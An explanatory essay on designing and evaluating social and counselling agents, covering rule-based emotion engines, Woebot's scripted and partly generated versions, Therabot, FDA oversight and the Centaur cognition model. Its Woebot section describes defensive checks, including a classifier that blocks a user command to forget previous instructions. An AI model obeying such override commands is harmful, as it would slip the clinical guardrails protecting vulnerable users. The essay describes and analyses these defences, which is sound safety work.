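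A rule's condition can also run code. "Mood(SELF)" looks like a belief, but the program runs a piece of code each time it checks the condition, and that code could be any program, even a chess engine. Students at the University of Lisbon used this feature for Walter, a character in the survival game *Don't Starve Together*. An early Walter with 19 decision rules survived for 1.8 days of the game. Later students connected him to a search algorithm, which compares possible courses of action before choosing one, and he survived for five days on average. The condition in the improved Walter's rule is still readable, but it shows only that Walter does whatever the search recommends.

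### Adding up wishes in Comme il Faut

FAtiMA's priorities allow a single rule to settle what John does. In Comme il Faut, many rules contribute to each decision. McCoy, Treanor and colleagues (2014), in *Social Story Worlds With Comme il Faut*, describe how the program recalculates, after every social exchange, what each character wants to do with each other character. It adds the weights of all the rules whose conditions are true:

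wish to act = Σ wᵢ, over every rule i that applies

In the earlier example, the two rules for greeting the waiter were worth +3 and −3. Suppose that both apply, that a third rule adds 2 because John wants to order, and that his wish to complain is 1. His wish to greet is 3 − 3 + 2 = 2, so he greets the waiter. If the author changes the −3 to −5, the total falls to 0 and John complains instead, even though the author edited only a rule about greetings. Once John has acted, the program uses a separate set of rules to determine whether the waiter accepts or rejects the approach.

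Authors can also write hard preconditions, which forbid an exchange outright. McCoy and colleagues give the example of two generals from opposing armies. A precondition can rule out an alliance between them, while a negative weight only makes it unlikely, because enough positive weights can override it. An auditor who wants a guarantee therefore has to find a precondition or check every other rule that might apply.

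*Prom Week*, a game about teenagers built on Comme il Faut, has more than 5,000 of these social considerations. Its developers write on the EIS Blog that no single one fully determines how a character feels about another, so characters are sometimes mean to their friends. This is a fair argument for using weighted rules to create varied behaviour by hand. However, combining so many considerations also makes a character's choices harder to explain briefly.

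The developers accepted so many rules because the usual alternative, scripting a separate continuation for every choice, is worse. With that approach, a story with ten choices and three options at each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible paths. Rules about social norms apply to any pair of characters, so the author can write them once. Dialogue tags save work similarly. In another post on the EIS Blog, the developers explain that a line can contain a generic insult tag, which becomes "crapface" when the athlete speaks and "emo" when the goth does.

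### GAMYGDALA hides the appraisal

Popescu, Broekens and van Someren (2013) considered the large rule set of *Prom Week* difficult to use for simulating emotions in other games. They designed their engine, GAMYGDALA, so that developers could add emotions without knowing appraisal theory, and compared it to the physics engines that games already use. A developer gives a ball a mass and a speed, and the physics engine calculates where it goes. In GAMYGDALA, the developer lists a character's goals and states how each event affects those goals, and the engine calculates the character's emotion.

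A ghost in *Pac-Man*, for example, might have the goals of catching Pac-Man, worth 0.7, and getting eaten, worth −1. When Pac-Man approaches, the engine produces hope. If Pac-Man can eat ghosts at that moment, the developer's annotations link his approach to getting eaten instead, and the engine produces fear. The developer doesn't have to decide whether the approach is "desirable" or "praiseworthy".

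Popescu and colleagues call this "black-box appraisal", though people more often describe neural networks as black boxes. But the engine follows the OCC model, and the project page at TU Delft offers it under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to read and change the code. Anyone who can program can therefore trace the ghost's fear to its source, although the game developer is not expected to. A theory-driven design can therefore be deliberately opaque to the author who uses it. FAtiMA also leaves the step from variables to emotions to its code, so it differs from GAMYGDALA only in degree.

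GAMYGDALA has a simpler interface than FAtiMA but a narrower range. It uses only the part of the OCC model that concerns goals, and leaves out standards and attitudes. Guimarães and colleagues ran their studies only on FAtiMA, so it is unknown whether developers make fewer mistakes with GAMYGDALA.

### What novices got wrong

In the first of three studies in *The Author's Journey*, 20 computer science students each answered ten questions after watching a ten-minute introduction. Half had already helped to build at least two FAtiMA scenarios and had at least ten hours of practice. The others had never used such a tool. Some questions asked for a rule to match a description, one tested the notation, and the rest described a situation and asked the students to work with the rules, for instance by predicting the result.

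| | Experienced | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, all ten questions | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| Correct on the first emotion question | 9 of 10 students | 3 of 10 students |
| Correct on the second emotion question | 8 of 10 students | 5 of 10 students |
| Average score, other eight questions | 7.3 | 6.9 |

The two emotion questions account for 0.9 of the 1.3-point gap between the groups. The difference on the other eight questions was not significant, and Guimarães and colleagues conclude that novices can understand beliefs, goals, actions and dialogue after a short introduction. The high scores support this, but it is less certain that novices do as well as experienced authors, since a study with groups of ten can easily miss a real difference. A rough 95% interval for the difference on those eight questions, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from 0.6 points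 in favour of the novices to 1.4 points in favour of the experienced students.

Guimarães and colleagues also suggest that emotional concepts become just as easy after some exposure. That may be true, but they compared novices with a separate group of experienced students instead of following novices over time. The experienced students, who had built several scenarios, may have found the ideas easier from the start. Even they rated the emotion questions among the hardest.

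The novices' average rating of their own competence rose from 4.0 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale over the session. It was then no longer significantly below the experienced students' rating, although seven of the ten novices had just got an emotion question wrong. An author who is confident but mistaken may write a faulty appraisal rule and see no reason to check it.

These results show that transparency differs from interpretability. Appraisal rules and action rules are equally visible and have the same layout, but the novices could read appraisal rules less well because doing so requires a theory they had known for only ten minutes.

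### What a scenario costs

In the second study, Guimarães and colleagues analysed coursework by 35 master's students in Lisbon, who worked in 16 groups. They counted "artefacts", meaning anything an author writes by hand, such as a rule, a condition, a belief or a line of dialogue, so a rule with two conditions counts as three artefacts.

Every group first had to implement the same nine-sentence story, in which Peter orders a hot dog, settles for a hamburger, finds it burnt and leaves without paying. This took 96 artefacts on average, including 18 lines of dialogue. The groups then invented their own scenarios, among them a blind date, a blackjack game and a stand-up comedy show. These averaged 179 artefacts, 57 lines of dialogue, three agents and between three and four endings. A typical run lasted about 15 cycles, and every agent has a chance to act in each cycle.

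Guimarães and colleagues estimate that one person would need about 21 hours to produce such a scenario, but the sum they give, eight hours times 2.3 group members plus five hours of learning, comes to 23.4. *The Author's Journey* gives the eight hours as the time each member spent, whereas *Towards Explainable Social Agent Authoring tools* gives them as the time for the whole group, in which case a single author would need about 13. Only 11 of the 16 groups supplied an estimate, and the standard deviation was almost six hours, so the evidence supports only a rough range of one and a half to three working days. That is still much more work than describing a language-model character, which a designer can do in a few sentences.

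The students wrote very little emotional content, although emotion is the feature that originally distinguished FAtiMA. Most of what they wrote was lines of dialogue and decision rules. One possible reason is misunderstanding, which the first study makes plausible. The assignment may also have contributed, because it required at least 15 dialogue states but let students choose which other components to use. *Towards Explainable Social Agent Authoring tools* adds a third possibility, that authors saw no benefit in emotional content because the tool did not display the characters' faces. The study does not show which of these explanations is right. Many of these agents probably behaved much like ordinary dialogue trees, and an auditor would have found few appraisal rules to inspect.

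Professional projects can avoid this problem by dividing the work. In the game *Space Modules Inc.*, students practise customer service with irritable owners of broken spaceships. According to Mascarenhas and colleagues, the research team set up a small number of appraisal and decision rules that responded to tags, such as the style of a line. Teaching experts then wrote all the dialogue and attached the tags. They could use what they knew about answering angry customers without learning what praiseworthiness does in the OCC model. This approach requires a research team.

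### Turning a story into rules

Guimarães and colleagues built an assisted version of the toolkit to address both the labour and the neglected emotions. The author types a short story, and the program drafts the rules in several steps.

1. It replaces pronouns with names, so that "he ordered a sandwich" becomes "John ordered a sandwich".
2. A language-processing tool extracts who did what to whom.
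3. The program looks up each verb in FrameNet, a database that groups words by the type of situation they describe.
4. Hand-written rules convert each type of situation into parts of a scenario. A verb of wanting, for instance, becomes a goal.
5. For emotion words, the program finds the closest of the OCC emotions, using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a computer has learned from text and that are similar for words with similar uses. A table then supplies the matching appraisal variables.
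6. The author sees the complete draft and accepts, edits or rejects it.

The whole process takes five to seven seconds. The assistant can also use GPT-3, an early large language model, to generate additional lines of dialogue, and it flags components that the author has neglected compared with earlier scenarios.

In this arrangement, the learned parts only help to write the agent. Once the author accepts the draft, John runs on the same kind of rules as before, and an auditor can read them without knowing anything about word vectors. However, the author's review has to keep unsuitable rules out, and the assistant helps most with emotion, where novices are least able to judge the result. If the story states that John was angry, the draft should contain negative values for desirability and praiseworthiness, attached to the slow service. An author who answered the emotion questions wrongly in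 the first study might not notice if the program attached those values to the sandwich instead.

The third study compared the two versions. Of its 22 participants, nearly all from computer science, ten used the assisted toolkit and 12 used the standard one. They turned two short stories into scenarios. In the first, a girl has to finish her lunch before she can go to the playground. In the second, John orders a sandwich, and the ending depends on whether the service is quick or slow.

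| Average artefacts per minute | Assisted | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Playground story, all artefacts | 1.50 | 0.94 |
| Playground story, emotional appraisal only | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Sandwich story, all artefacts | 1.97 | 1.12 |
| Sandwich story, emotional appraisal only | 0.31 | 0.11 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The gain in emotional content is the most interesting, since students had left this out of their coursework. But an artefact that a participant accepts with a click counts as much as one written from scratch, so the table partly measures how fast the program can produce rules. The assisted group also started with an advantage, since six of its 10 participants were experienced users, compared with five of 12 in the other group.

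Usage logs from nine participants suggest that they did not accept everything the story converter produced. They ran it about seven times each on average and accepted its output fewer than four times, often after rewording the story. Afterwards, the 22 participants took a five-question comprehension test, and scores were similar with the assistant (8.7 out of 10) and without it (8.2). A test this small could not have detected a modest loss of understanding.

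Participants' comments suggest that visible rules did not always help them find mistakes. One wrote that "some log of what is happening would be very helpful". Another had trouble remembering the exact names of beliefs when writing conditions. The program matches names literally, so if the author stores "Hungry(John)" but writes a condition about "IsHungry(John)", the condition will not match and John will not eat the food in front of him.

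Speed is also a doubtful measure of success. The unaided participants in the third study produced 1.12 artefacts per minute for the sandwich story, or 67 per hour. The coursework groups produced 10 to 24 per hour of labour on Peter's hamburger, depending on how one interprets their reported four hours. The students were hardly that much slower at the same work. They had to hand in a working scenario, whereas the participants in the third study had a suggested limit of 25 minutes and some left their scenarios incomplete. Testing and repair presumably take much of an author's time, and a count of artefacts per minute leaves them out.

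Guimarães and colleagues also assume that a scenario's complexity rises in proportion to its number of artefacts, although the possible interactions between rules grow faster than the number of rules. Counting artefacts also penalises good design, because one general rule for eating covers every edible thing in the restaurant, but an author who wrote a separate rule for each dish would appear several times as productive.

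All three studies recruited students, almost all of them in computer science. The instructors and therapists these tools are meant for may find the notation harder and the emotions easier than the students did. The assisted authors gave their characters more emotional rules, but the researchers did not ask anyone to play the finished scenarios and judge the characters, so it is unknown whether those characters behaved any more like people.

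## Woebot, with scripted and with generated replies

Woebot, a counselling chatbot for people with anxiety or low mood, was released to the public in 2017. New Atlas' *Therapy shock* reports that users in 120 countries had more than two million conversations with it. Its developer also built a version in which a language model wrote some of the replies, then compared the two versions in a randomised trial.

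### Written lines, learned sorting

Woebot guided its users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people learn to notice a negative thought, find the distortion in it and reword it. According to Woebot Health, the company that made it, in-house writers wrote every line Woebot said, and clinicians reviewed the lines. For clinical programmes, the company also had the lines rated for how closely they matched the best evidence-based treatment. The conversation followed a large decision tree modelled on the way clinicians approach a problem.

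Users could type whatever they liked, however, so the program had to work out which branch of the tree suited them. It did this with classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort text into categories. Woebot Health lists five:

- the user's problem, such as relationships, sleep or money
- the user's mood
- what the user is doing at the moment
- interruptions, when the user stops following the prompts
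- concerning language, such as an intention to harm oneself

Suppose a user is worried that their coworkers don't like them. Woebot replies that this sounds like stress or anxiety and a relationship problem, and asks whether that is right. People approved the wording in advance, but a classifier selected the two categories. Woebot therefore combined the two designs. Its possible replies were based on a theory of therapy, and learned classifiers determined when it used them.

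Alison Darcy, the psychologist who founded the company, thought this arrangement could tolerate mistakes. She argues on Woebot Health's site that the therapy focuses on the user's own thoughts, so it can succeed without perfect understanding. The question at the end also lets the user correct the program.

In 2023 the company argued publicly that language models were not ready for mental healthcare. It said that they tended to invent facts, and cited reports of models calling users bad people or declaring love to them. An agent restricted to approved lines can say such things only if someone has written them. The company nevertheless began a study of generated replies that year.

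### The checks around the language model

Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, describe the version they built. The company had tried 11 language models beforehand. Most features in the trial used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long superseded. A user's message and the model's reply went through several checks:

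1. A classifier looks for concerning language. If it finds any, the program keeps the message away from the language model and offers the user a list of helplines.
2. A second classifier checks that the message is on topic. It should accept a typing error such as "maybr", but stop gibberish or a command to forget previous instructions.
3. The program sends the message to the model with a set of rules that clinicians helped to write. The model must not diagnose, give medical advice, answer off-topic questions or use offensive language, even to repeat the user's words. If it cannot answer, it should apologise and repeat its request.
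4. A content filter from Microsoft, which hosted the model, examines both the prompt and the reply for hateful, sexual or violent content and for language about self-harm.
5. The program checks that the reply has the required format and contains no word from a banned list. Only then does the user see it.

These checks protect against some kinds of failure better than others. The rule against diagnosis, for example, depends mainly on the model following its instructions. Microsoft's filter looks for other things, and a list of banned words will stop "you may have bipolar disorder" only if it includes the name of the disorder. It is also unclear which checks mattered in the trial, or how often the model would have failed without them. Campellone and colleagues suggest removing the checks one at a time in a later study.

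Even in this version, generated text was probably a small part of the conversation. The 81 people who used it averaged 267 exchanges each, or about 21,600 in total, and the model wrote 2,207 replies, roughly one for every ten exchanges. The trial therefore compared a scripted agent with a mostly scripted one that generated some replies, which is narrower than a comparison of rules with generative AI.

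### Two weeks with each version

The trial took place in October and November 2023 with 160 adults in the United States. The researchers excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or reported suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent. They assigned 81 participants to the generative version and 79 to the scripted one, without telling them which they had.

| Average or share | Generative | Scripted |
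|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (scale from 8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with Woebot after three days (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Bond at the end (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Exchanges | 267 | 342 |
| Users confirmed Woebot's summary of their problem | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Participants who guessed their version correctly | 66% | 34% |

All the authors worked for Woebot Health. They recruited too few people to test differences between the groups for statistical significance, and they present the figures only as descriptions.

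Participants apparently could not tell the two versions apart, which is useful evidence about believability. In the last row of the table, 34% of the scripted group guessed correctly, so up to 66% thought they had the generative version, the same share as in the group that really had it. Satisfaction and the bond with Woebot were also similar in both groups, so a script that experts had refined for years did not seem more limited to its users than one with generated passages. However, two weeks may be too short for users to become annoyed by the repetition that is unavoidable with a script.

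The only large difference is in the accuracy of the summaries. Users rejected or failed to confirm 80 of 258 summaries from the scripted version, but only six of 292 from the generative one. Each user accounted for several summaries, so the figures are less certain than they look. But even if each user had given the same answer every time, a rough 95% interval for the gap between the two rates would run from 18 to 40 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

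A more serious doubt about the 98% agreement rate is that some of the agreement may have come from replies that added very little. In the published example, a user writes that the day was stressful and that they are depressed. The program answers that the stress of the day seems to have left them feeling down, and the user agrees. It is hard to disagree with a paraphrase of one's own words. The scripted version, by contrast, had to choose a category, which could be plainly wrong.

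Darcy reported separately that symptoms fell in both groups, with no difference between them. The trial was too small to detect a modest difference. It also had no untreated group, so it cannot show that either version caused the improvement.

After the trial, two members of the study team read each generated reply and marked it as a pass or a fail. A reply failed if it gave advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. All 2,207 replies passed, but the reviewers noted four that were undesired. Three were in Spanish, all sent in one session to a user who had typed a Spanish word such as "bien". The fourth went to a user who had written only that they felt hungover. The program replied that a hangover can mean "having a good time and creating memories".

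A clinician reviewing a script would probably have deleted that last line, since the program had no information about the user's drinking. It passed because no rule on the list prohibited it, so a perfect score shows only that none of the listed failures occurred. Campellone and colleagues also classify the Spanish replies inconsistently, counting them as passes in their results but calling them a "guardrail break" in their discussion.

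### Reading a script and sampling replies

Suppose a scripted agent has 5,000 lines. An auditor who spends 30 seconds on each can read them all in about 42 hours, and will then know every sentence the agent can produce. The auditor can't do this for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token reply can take 50,000²⁰ forms, or about 10⁹⁴. Most are gibberish, but the rest are still too many to list, so the auditor has to rely on a sample.

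The Woebot team read every generated reply from the trial, so its record of those two weeks is complete. The difficulty is the next two weeks. If every reply has the same probability p of failing, and the replies are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in 2,207 replies is (1 − p)²²⁰⁷. The largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the upper 95% bound:

(1 − p)²²⁰⁷ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/2207 ≈ 0.14%

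The clean result is thus compatible with a perfect system, but also with one that fails about once in 740 replies.

The replies were not independent, because replies to the same user share that user's problem and way of writing, and three of the four undesired replies came from a single session. Counting users instead avoids this problem. None of the 81 users received a failed reply, and solving (1 − q)⁸¹ = 0.05 gives q ≈ 3.6%. The trial therefore cannot rule out that about one user in 28, or 3,600 in 100,000, would receive at least one failed reply within two weeks. To lower the bound to one user in 10,000, reviewers would have to follow about 30,000 users and find no failures.

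For a counselling agent, rare failures may matter more than average performance. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, cite a test of five general-purpose language models on conversations about mental-health crises. Harmful replies were rare, but they were more common with some models and some kinds of crisis than with others. The researchers who ran the test concluded that safety should be judged by these rare harmful replies.

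The bound also applies only to similar users, the same checks and the same model. The trial excluded people at high risk of suicide, who might have received different replies. If the developer replaces the model, the count restarts from zero. Golden and Aboujaoude point out that companies often update closed models without notice, and want every evaluation to state which version it covers. A revised script is much easier to audit. If a writer changes 20 lines, the auditor reads those 20 and checks where they occur.

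But an auditor could read all 5,000 lines of the script, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still miss that the program can choose a line for the wrong input. For example, a user might say she has not slept properly since her father died. If the classifier files this under sleep problems, Woebot will offer sound, clinically approved advice about bedtimes that doesn't address her grief. The 80 unconfirmed summaries in the scripted group were errors of this type, or at least looked like errors to the users. Because Woebot asked for confirmation, users could correct many of them.

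A missed warning sign is harder to correct. Both versions used the same type of classifier to detect concerning language, which flagged 17 participants in the generative group and 13 in the scripted group at least once. Campellone and colleagues do not report how many concerning messages the classifier missed. If it misses a threat of self-harm, the scripted Woebot may continue with its exercise, in wording that a clinician approved. Woebot Health described the app as unsuitable for crises, and its staff did not review flagged messages in real time.

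To find out how often this happens, an auditor has to run the classifier on labelled messages. As before, if it catches all of 300 concerning messages, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%. A scripted agent with a learned classifier therefore needs sampling too. The auditor can read the script to find the worst sentence the agent could produce, but can only estimate how often it will choose an unsuitable one. With the generative version, the auditor has to estimate both, unless inspecting the model's internal activity can eventually supply some of the missing evidence.

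### Therabot and the evidence of benefit

A counselling agent may be safe but useless. The best-known evidence that a generative one can help comes from Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. According to the Associated Press article *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast moving and complicated landscape of AI therapy apps*, the researchers trained it on vignettes and transcripts they had written to illustrate good replies. Experts thus gave Therabot examples to learn from, whereas they had written Woebot's lines in full. Therabot's conversations were also open-ended and did not follow a tree, as Woebot's did.

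In a 2025 trial of Therabot, Heinz and colleagues studied 210 adults who had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Xi (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* that Therabot's users improved more than people on a waiting list. Golden and Aboujaoude report that the difference was significant after both four and eight weeks. Users sent 260 messages on average and rated their working relationship with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist.

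This is stronger evidence of benefit than the Woebot trial offers, but it doesn't show that generated replies work better than scripted ones. People on a waiting list know they are not being treated, so some of the improvement may have come from attention and hope, which a scripted chatbot could also have provided. Participants also rated their own symptoms, and nobody has repeated the trial independently.

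Accounts of the human supervision differ as well. Golden and Aboujaoude write that clinicians reviewed every generated message before it reached a participant. The Associated Press describes a person who monitored every interaction and intervened when a reply was harmful or departed from the evidence. If clinicians filtered the messages in advance, the trial tested a language model and a clinician together, and its results show little about the model alone. If the supervisor intervened afterwards, participants saw the model's own replies, but with a safeguard that an ordinary app would lack. In both accounts a person read every message, which would be expensive for a service with a million users.

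### What the FDA asked for

Woebot's readable script was not enough to keep the app on the market. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) announced that the company would retire the app on 30 June 2025. Darcy attributed the decision to the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, reports that these requirements were a problem even before the company tried to add generated replies. Language models made them harder to meet, because the FDA had given no guidance on how to test products based on them. Golden and Aboujaoude interpret the closure as also reflecting a general preference for more adaptive, generative systems, though Darcy did not give this as a reason.

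Woebot's clinicians had reviewed every scripted line, but the company still faced the cost of proving that the product worked, because reading a script cannot establish that. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that many people in mental-health trials improve on a placebo, so developers typically compare a device with a sham version, or with another active one, that matches it in everything except the therapeutic element. By the time the summary was published, the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none for mental health, and fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices without AI.

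The advisory committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss a hypothetical prescription chatbot, based on a language model, that would treat adults with major depression at home. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members wanted trials to measure outcomes suited to the condition, enrol patients like those who would use the device, and count false negatives as well as adverse events. They doubted that waiting lists were suitable controls. For a chatbot that would diagnose and treat people without a clinician, they wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators, and suggested that developers might have to show that it performs as well as a device with human involvement. They also wanted monitoring after approval to track the same measures over time.

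The law firm Orrick's account, *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025), adds that developers should test the chatbot with a representative range of invented users, begin with close supervision by clinicians, and relax that supervision only as the evidence permits.

Neither trial would satisfy this list. The Woebot team tested with 42 invented users before its trial and found no violations, and its scripted version was a better control than a waiting list. But the trial lasted two weeks, excluded the people at greatest risk and did not count the classifier's misses. Therabot's trial was longer and measured symptoms, but it used the kind of control the committee doubted.

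The Woebot trial may still be a useful model for keeping participants in a chatbot study from knowing which treatment they have. An FDA official said at the meeting that the agency was open to advice on how to do this, according to Law360, a legal news service. The scripted version of Woebot hid the difference rather well, as the participants' guesses show. Developers could therefore use a scripted agent as the control when they test a generative one. However, a good script may itself be an effective treatment, so if the two agents performed equally well, the result would be hard to interpret.

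Within weeks of the meeting, the FDA cleared its first device in which patients deal directly with a language model. Golden and Aboujaoude describe it as a narrowly bounded tool for managing insulin. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices (FDA, 2026). According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, the paper describes a possible approval process in which developers would first test a device's competence on benchmarks and then confirm the results clinically. The paper also proposes assessing risk on two axes, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) identifies as how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be.

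Neither axis directly concerns whether an outsider can read the device's replies in advance. A script might still help on the second, because it limits what an incorrect output can contain. It would not help if the device missed a threat of suicide, because the harm would come from an ordinary reply at the wrong moment.

The FDA's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period ended on 19 October, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency received hundreds of responses. On 20 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published *Science & Tech Spotlight: AI Chatbots and Mental Health*. It found that the FDA had not yet authorised any chatbot for mental-health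 care. Two companies were advertising that the FDA had granted their chatbots a designation for faster review, which does not guarantee authorisation.

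## Centaur, a model trained on millions of human choices

The Woebot trial compared a scripted agent with a partly generated one mainly through users' ratings, which measure believability. Centaur allows a more direct test of realism. A team led by researchers at Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre, trained this language model to respond as people do in psychological experiments, then compared its predictions with people's choices and with the predictions of hand-written theories. Most of the experiments involve gambles, slot machines or memory tests, not conversation, so Centaur is a social agent only in that it takes the place of a human participant.

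The evidence that Centaur predicts what people do is much stronger than the evidence that it explains how they think. Helmholtz Munich says it does both, in a press release distributed by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, whereas earlier models could either explain transparently or predict reliably.

### From experiments to text

For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected public data from 160 experiments and transcribed every participant's session into text. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. A typical transcript begins with the instructions, for example to choose repeatedly between slot machines B and C, then lists each key the person pressed and the points it earned. In other experiments, people picked the odd one out of three objects or predicted the weather from tarot cards.

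The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They left its 70 billion weights unchanged and trained small sets of new weights, called adapters, which they added throughout the network. The adapters contain about 105 million weights, 0.15% as many as the original model. The training algorithm counted errors only at the points where a person had responded, so Centaur learned to predict people's responses and not the wording of the instructions. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

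A researcher gives Centaur a transcript that stops just before a choice. Centaur then assigns a probability to each option, such as 70% to machine B and 30% to machine C.

### New participants and altered tasks

Binz and colleagues scored each prediction by its negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. Lower scores are better. A probability of 70% gives a score of 0.36, 30% gives 1.20, and random guessing between two options gives 0.69.

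They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the remaining 10%. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models that researchers had specified by hand, each for a particular type of task. One of these, the Rescorla–Wagner model, learns the value V of a slot machine from each reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

If a machine valued at 4 pays out 10, a learning rate α of 0.5 raises its value to 7. Anyone can check this by hand, and α has an obvious meaning.

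| Average score (lower is better) | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Known task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | No suitable model |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the cognitive models did in all but one experiment. Its average score corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the person's actual choice, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Binz and colleagues also tested it on six kinds of experiment that were not in Psych-101. It predicted people's behaviour better than Llama did in all six, although in one, a long sequence of decisions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

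The comparison was somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants, but *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers typically fit such models to each individual. Centaur could adapt to individuals because the transcript contained their earlier choices. In the task with a third option, the cognitive model had to use parameters fitted to a two-option task, and it did only slightly better than guessing, which scores 1.10. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) also objects that the comparison left out cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar, which are large hand-built programs that model memory, learning and action together.

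Even so, Centaur's lead on familiar experiments is large, and others have reproduced it with much smaller models. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models on Psych-101. With large enough adapters, a model with 0.6 billion weights predicted new participants' choices as well as their reproduction of the 70-billion-weight Centaur did. Even a model of that size is far from simulatable, since a person doing one multiplication per second would need about 19 years to compute a single token.

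Size mattered more when Oh and Gobet tested the models on 18 experiments outside Psych-101. The best model without this training was a version of Qwen3 with 14 billion weights. All fourteen trained models beat it on Psych-101, but only three beat it on the new experiments. A model of that size is a hard comparison for the smallest models, but the result suggests that much of what they learn from Psych-101 is specific to the kinds of experiment it contains.

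### Running without a human record

In these tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and was always given the person's actual earlier choices. A simulated participant has no such record, so the program has to add Centaur's own choices to the transcript and continue from there. Researchers call this open-loop simulation.

Binz and colleagues tried this in three experiments. In a task with two slot machines, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, and they explored the less familiar machine about equally. In a task about spaceships and planets, some people repeat what has worked, while others plan ahead using what they know about the routes. Centaur's runs included both styles and mixtures of them, so it reproduced some of the variety among people as well as their average behaviour.

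In the third and most social experiment, participants predicted another player's moves in four economic games. The other player was either a person or an artificial agent whose moves had matching statistics. Centaur predicted the human players correctly 64% of the time and the artificial ones only 35% of the time. People in the original study had also found the human players easier to predict. Binz and colleagues take this as confirmation that Centaur fails to predict non-human behaviour. The result does count against the suspicion that Centaur can pick up any regular sequence equally well.

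However, it concerns only Centaur as they trained it. Orr and colleagues argue that the same method would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity. For instance, it could learn from invented participants whose memories became clearer over time, which no serious theory of memory allows. A good theory rules out some behaviour in advance, but Centaur's only limits are those it happened to get from its training data.

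Namazova and colleagues doubt that Centaur can replace participants even in familiar tasks. They stress that a model can predict the next choice well and still generate unrealistic behaviour. For example, a person might play two slot machines for 100 rounds, starting with the first machine, which is better until the odds reverse without warning at round 50. The person notices after a few losses and switches for good at round 56. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice will correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the model plays by itself, it will never switch machines.

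They tested Centaur on a task of this type, in which one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20% until the reversal. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama, but when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the reversal. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama's runs looked more like the expected pattern. The comparison data came from a Rescorla–Wagner model, not from people, so the test shows more clearly that Centaur failed to adapt than that it failed to match human data.

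Their second test did use human data, from the two-machine task in which Binz and colleagues had found a close match. People in this task explore more when they have six free choices left than when they have one, and they choose the better machine more often over the six choices. Namazova and colleagues found neither pattern to a comparable degree in Centaur's runs. The two teams' results are compatible, because Binz and colleagues compared total reward and a single estimate of exploration, and a simulation can match both even if its choices change differently over time. How choices change over time may be what matters to a researcher who wants to try out an experiment on simulated participants before recruiting people, a use that Binz and colleagues suggest for Centaur.

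The third test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Participants must work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback, then notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people, by sticking to the old rule and by losing track of the right one. A hand-specified model predicted and generated people's behaviour better than Centaur did.

### Whether Centaur uses the task

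Centaur might also predict well for the wrong reason. People's choices follow patterns, such as repeating or alternating, and a model could exploit these without using the description of the experiment. Xie and Zhu (2025) report in the abstract of *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the prompt left out the task, but did worse than them on other tasks when the prompt left out earlier choices.

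In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the prompt in three ways for the four tasks in which Centaur had done best.

| Prompt | What Centaur saw | Tasks in which it beat the cognitive models |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | The record of the session only | 4 of 4 |
| False instructions | An order always to answer J, then the record | 4 of 4 |
| No context | Only the list of earlier choices | 2 of 4 |

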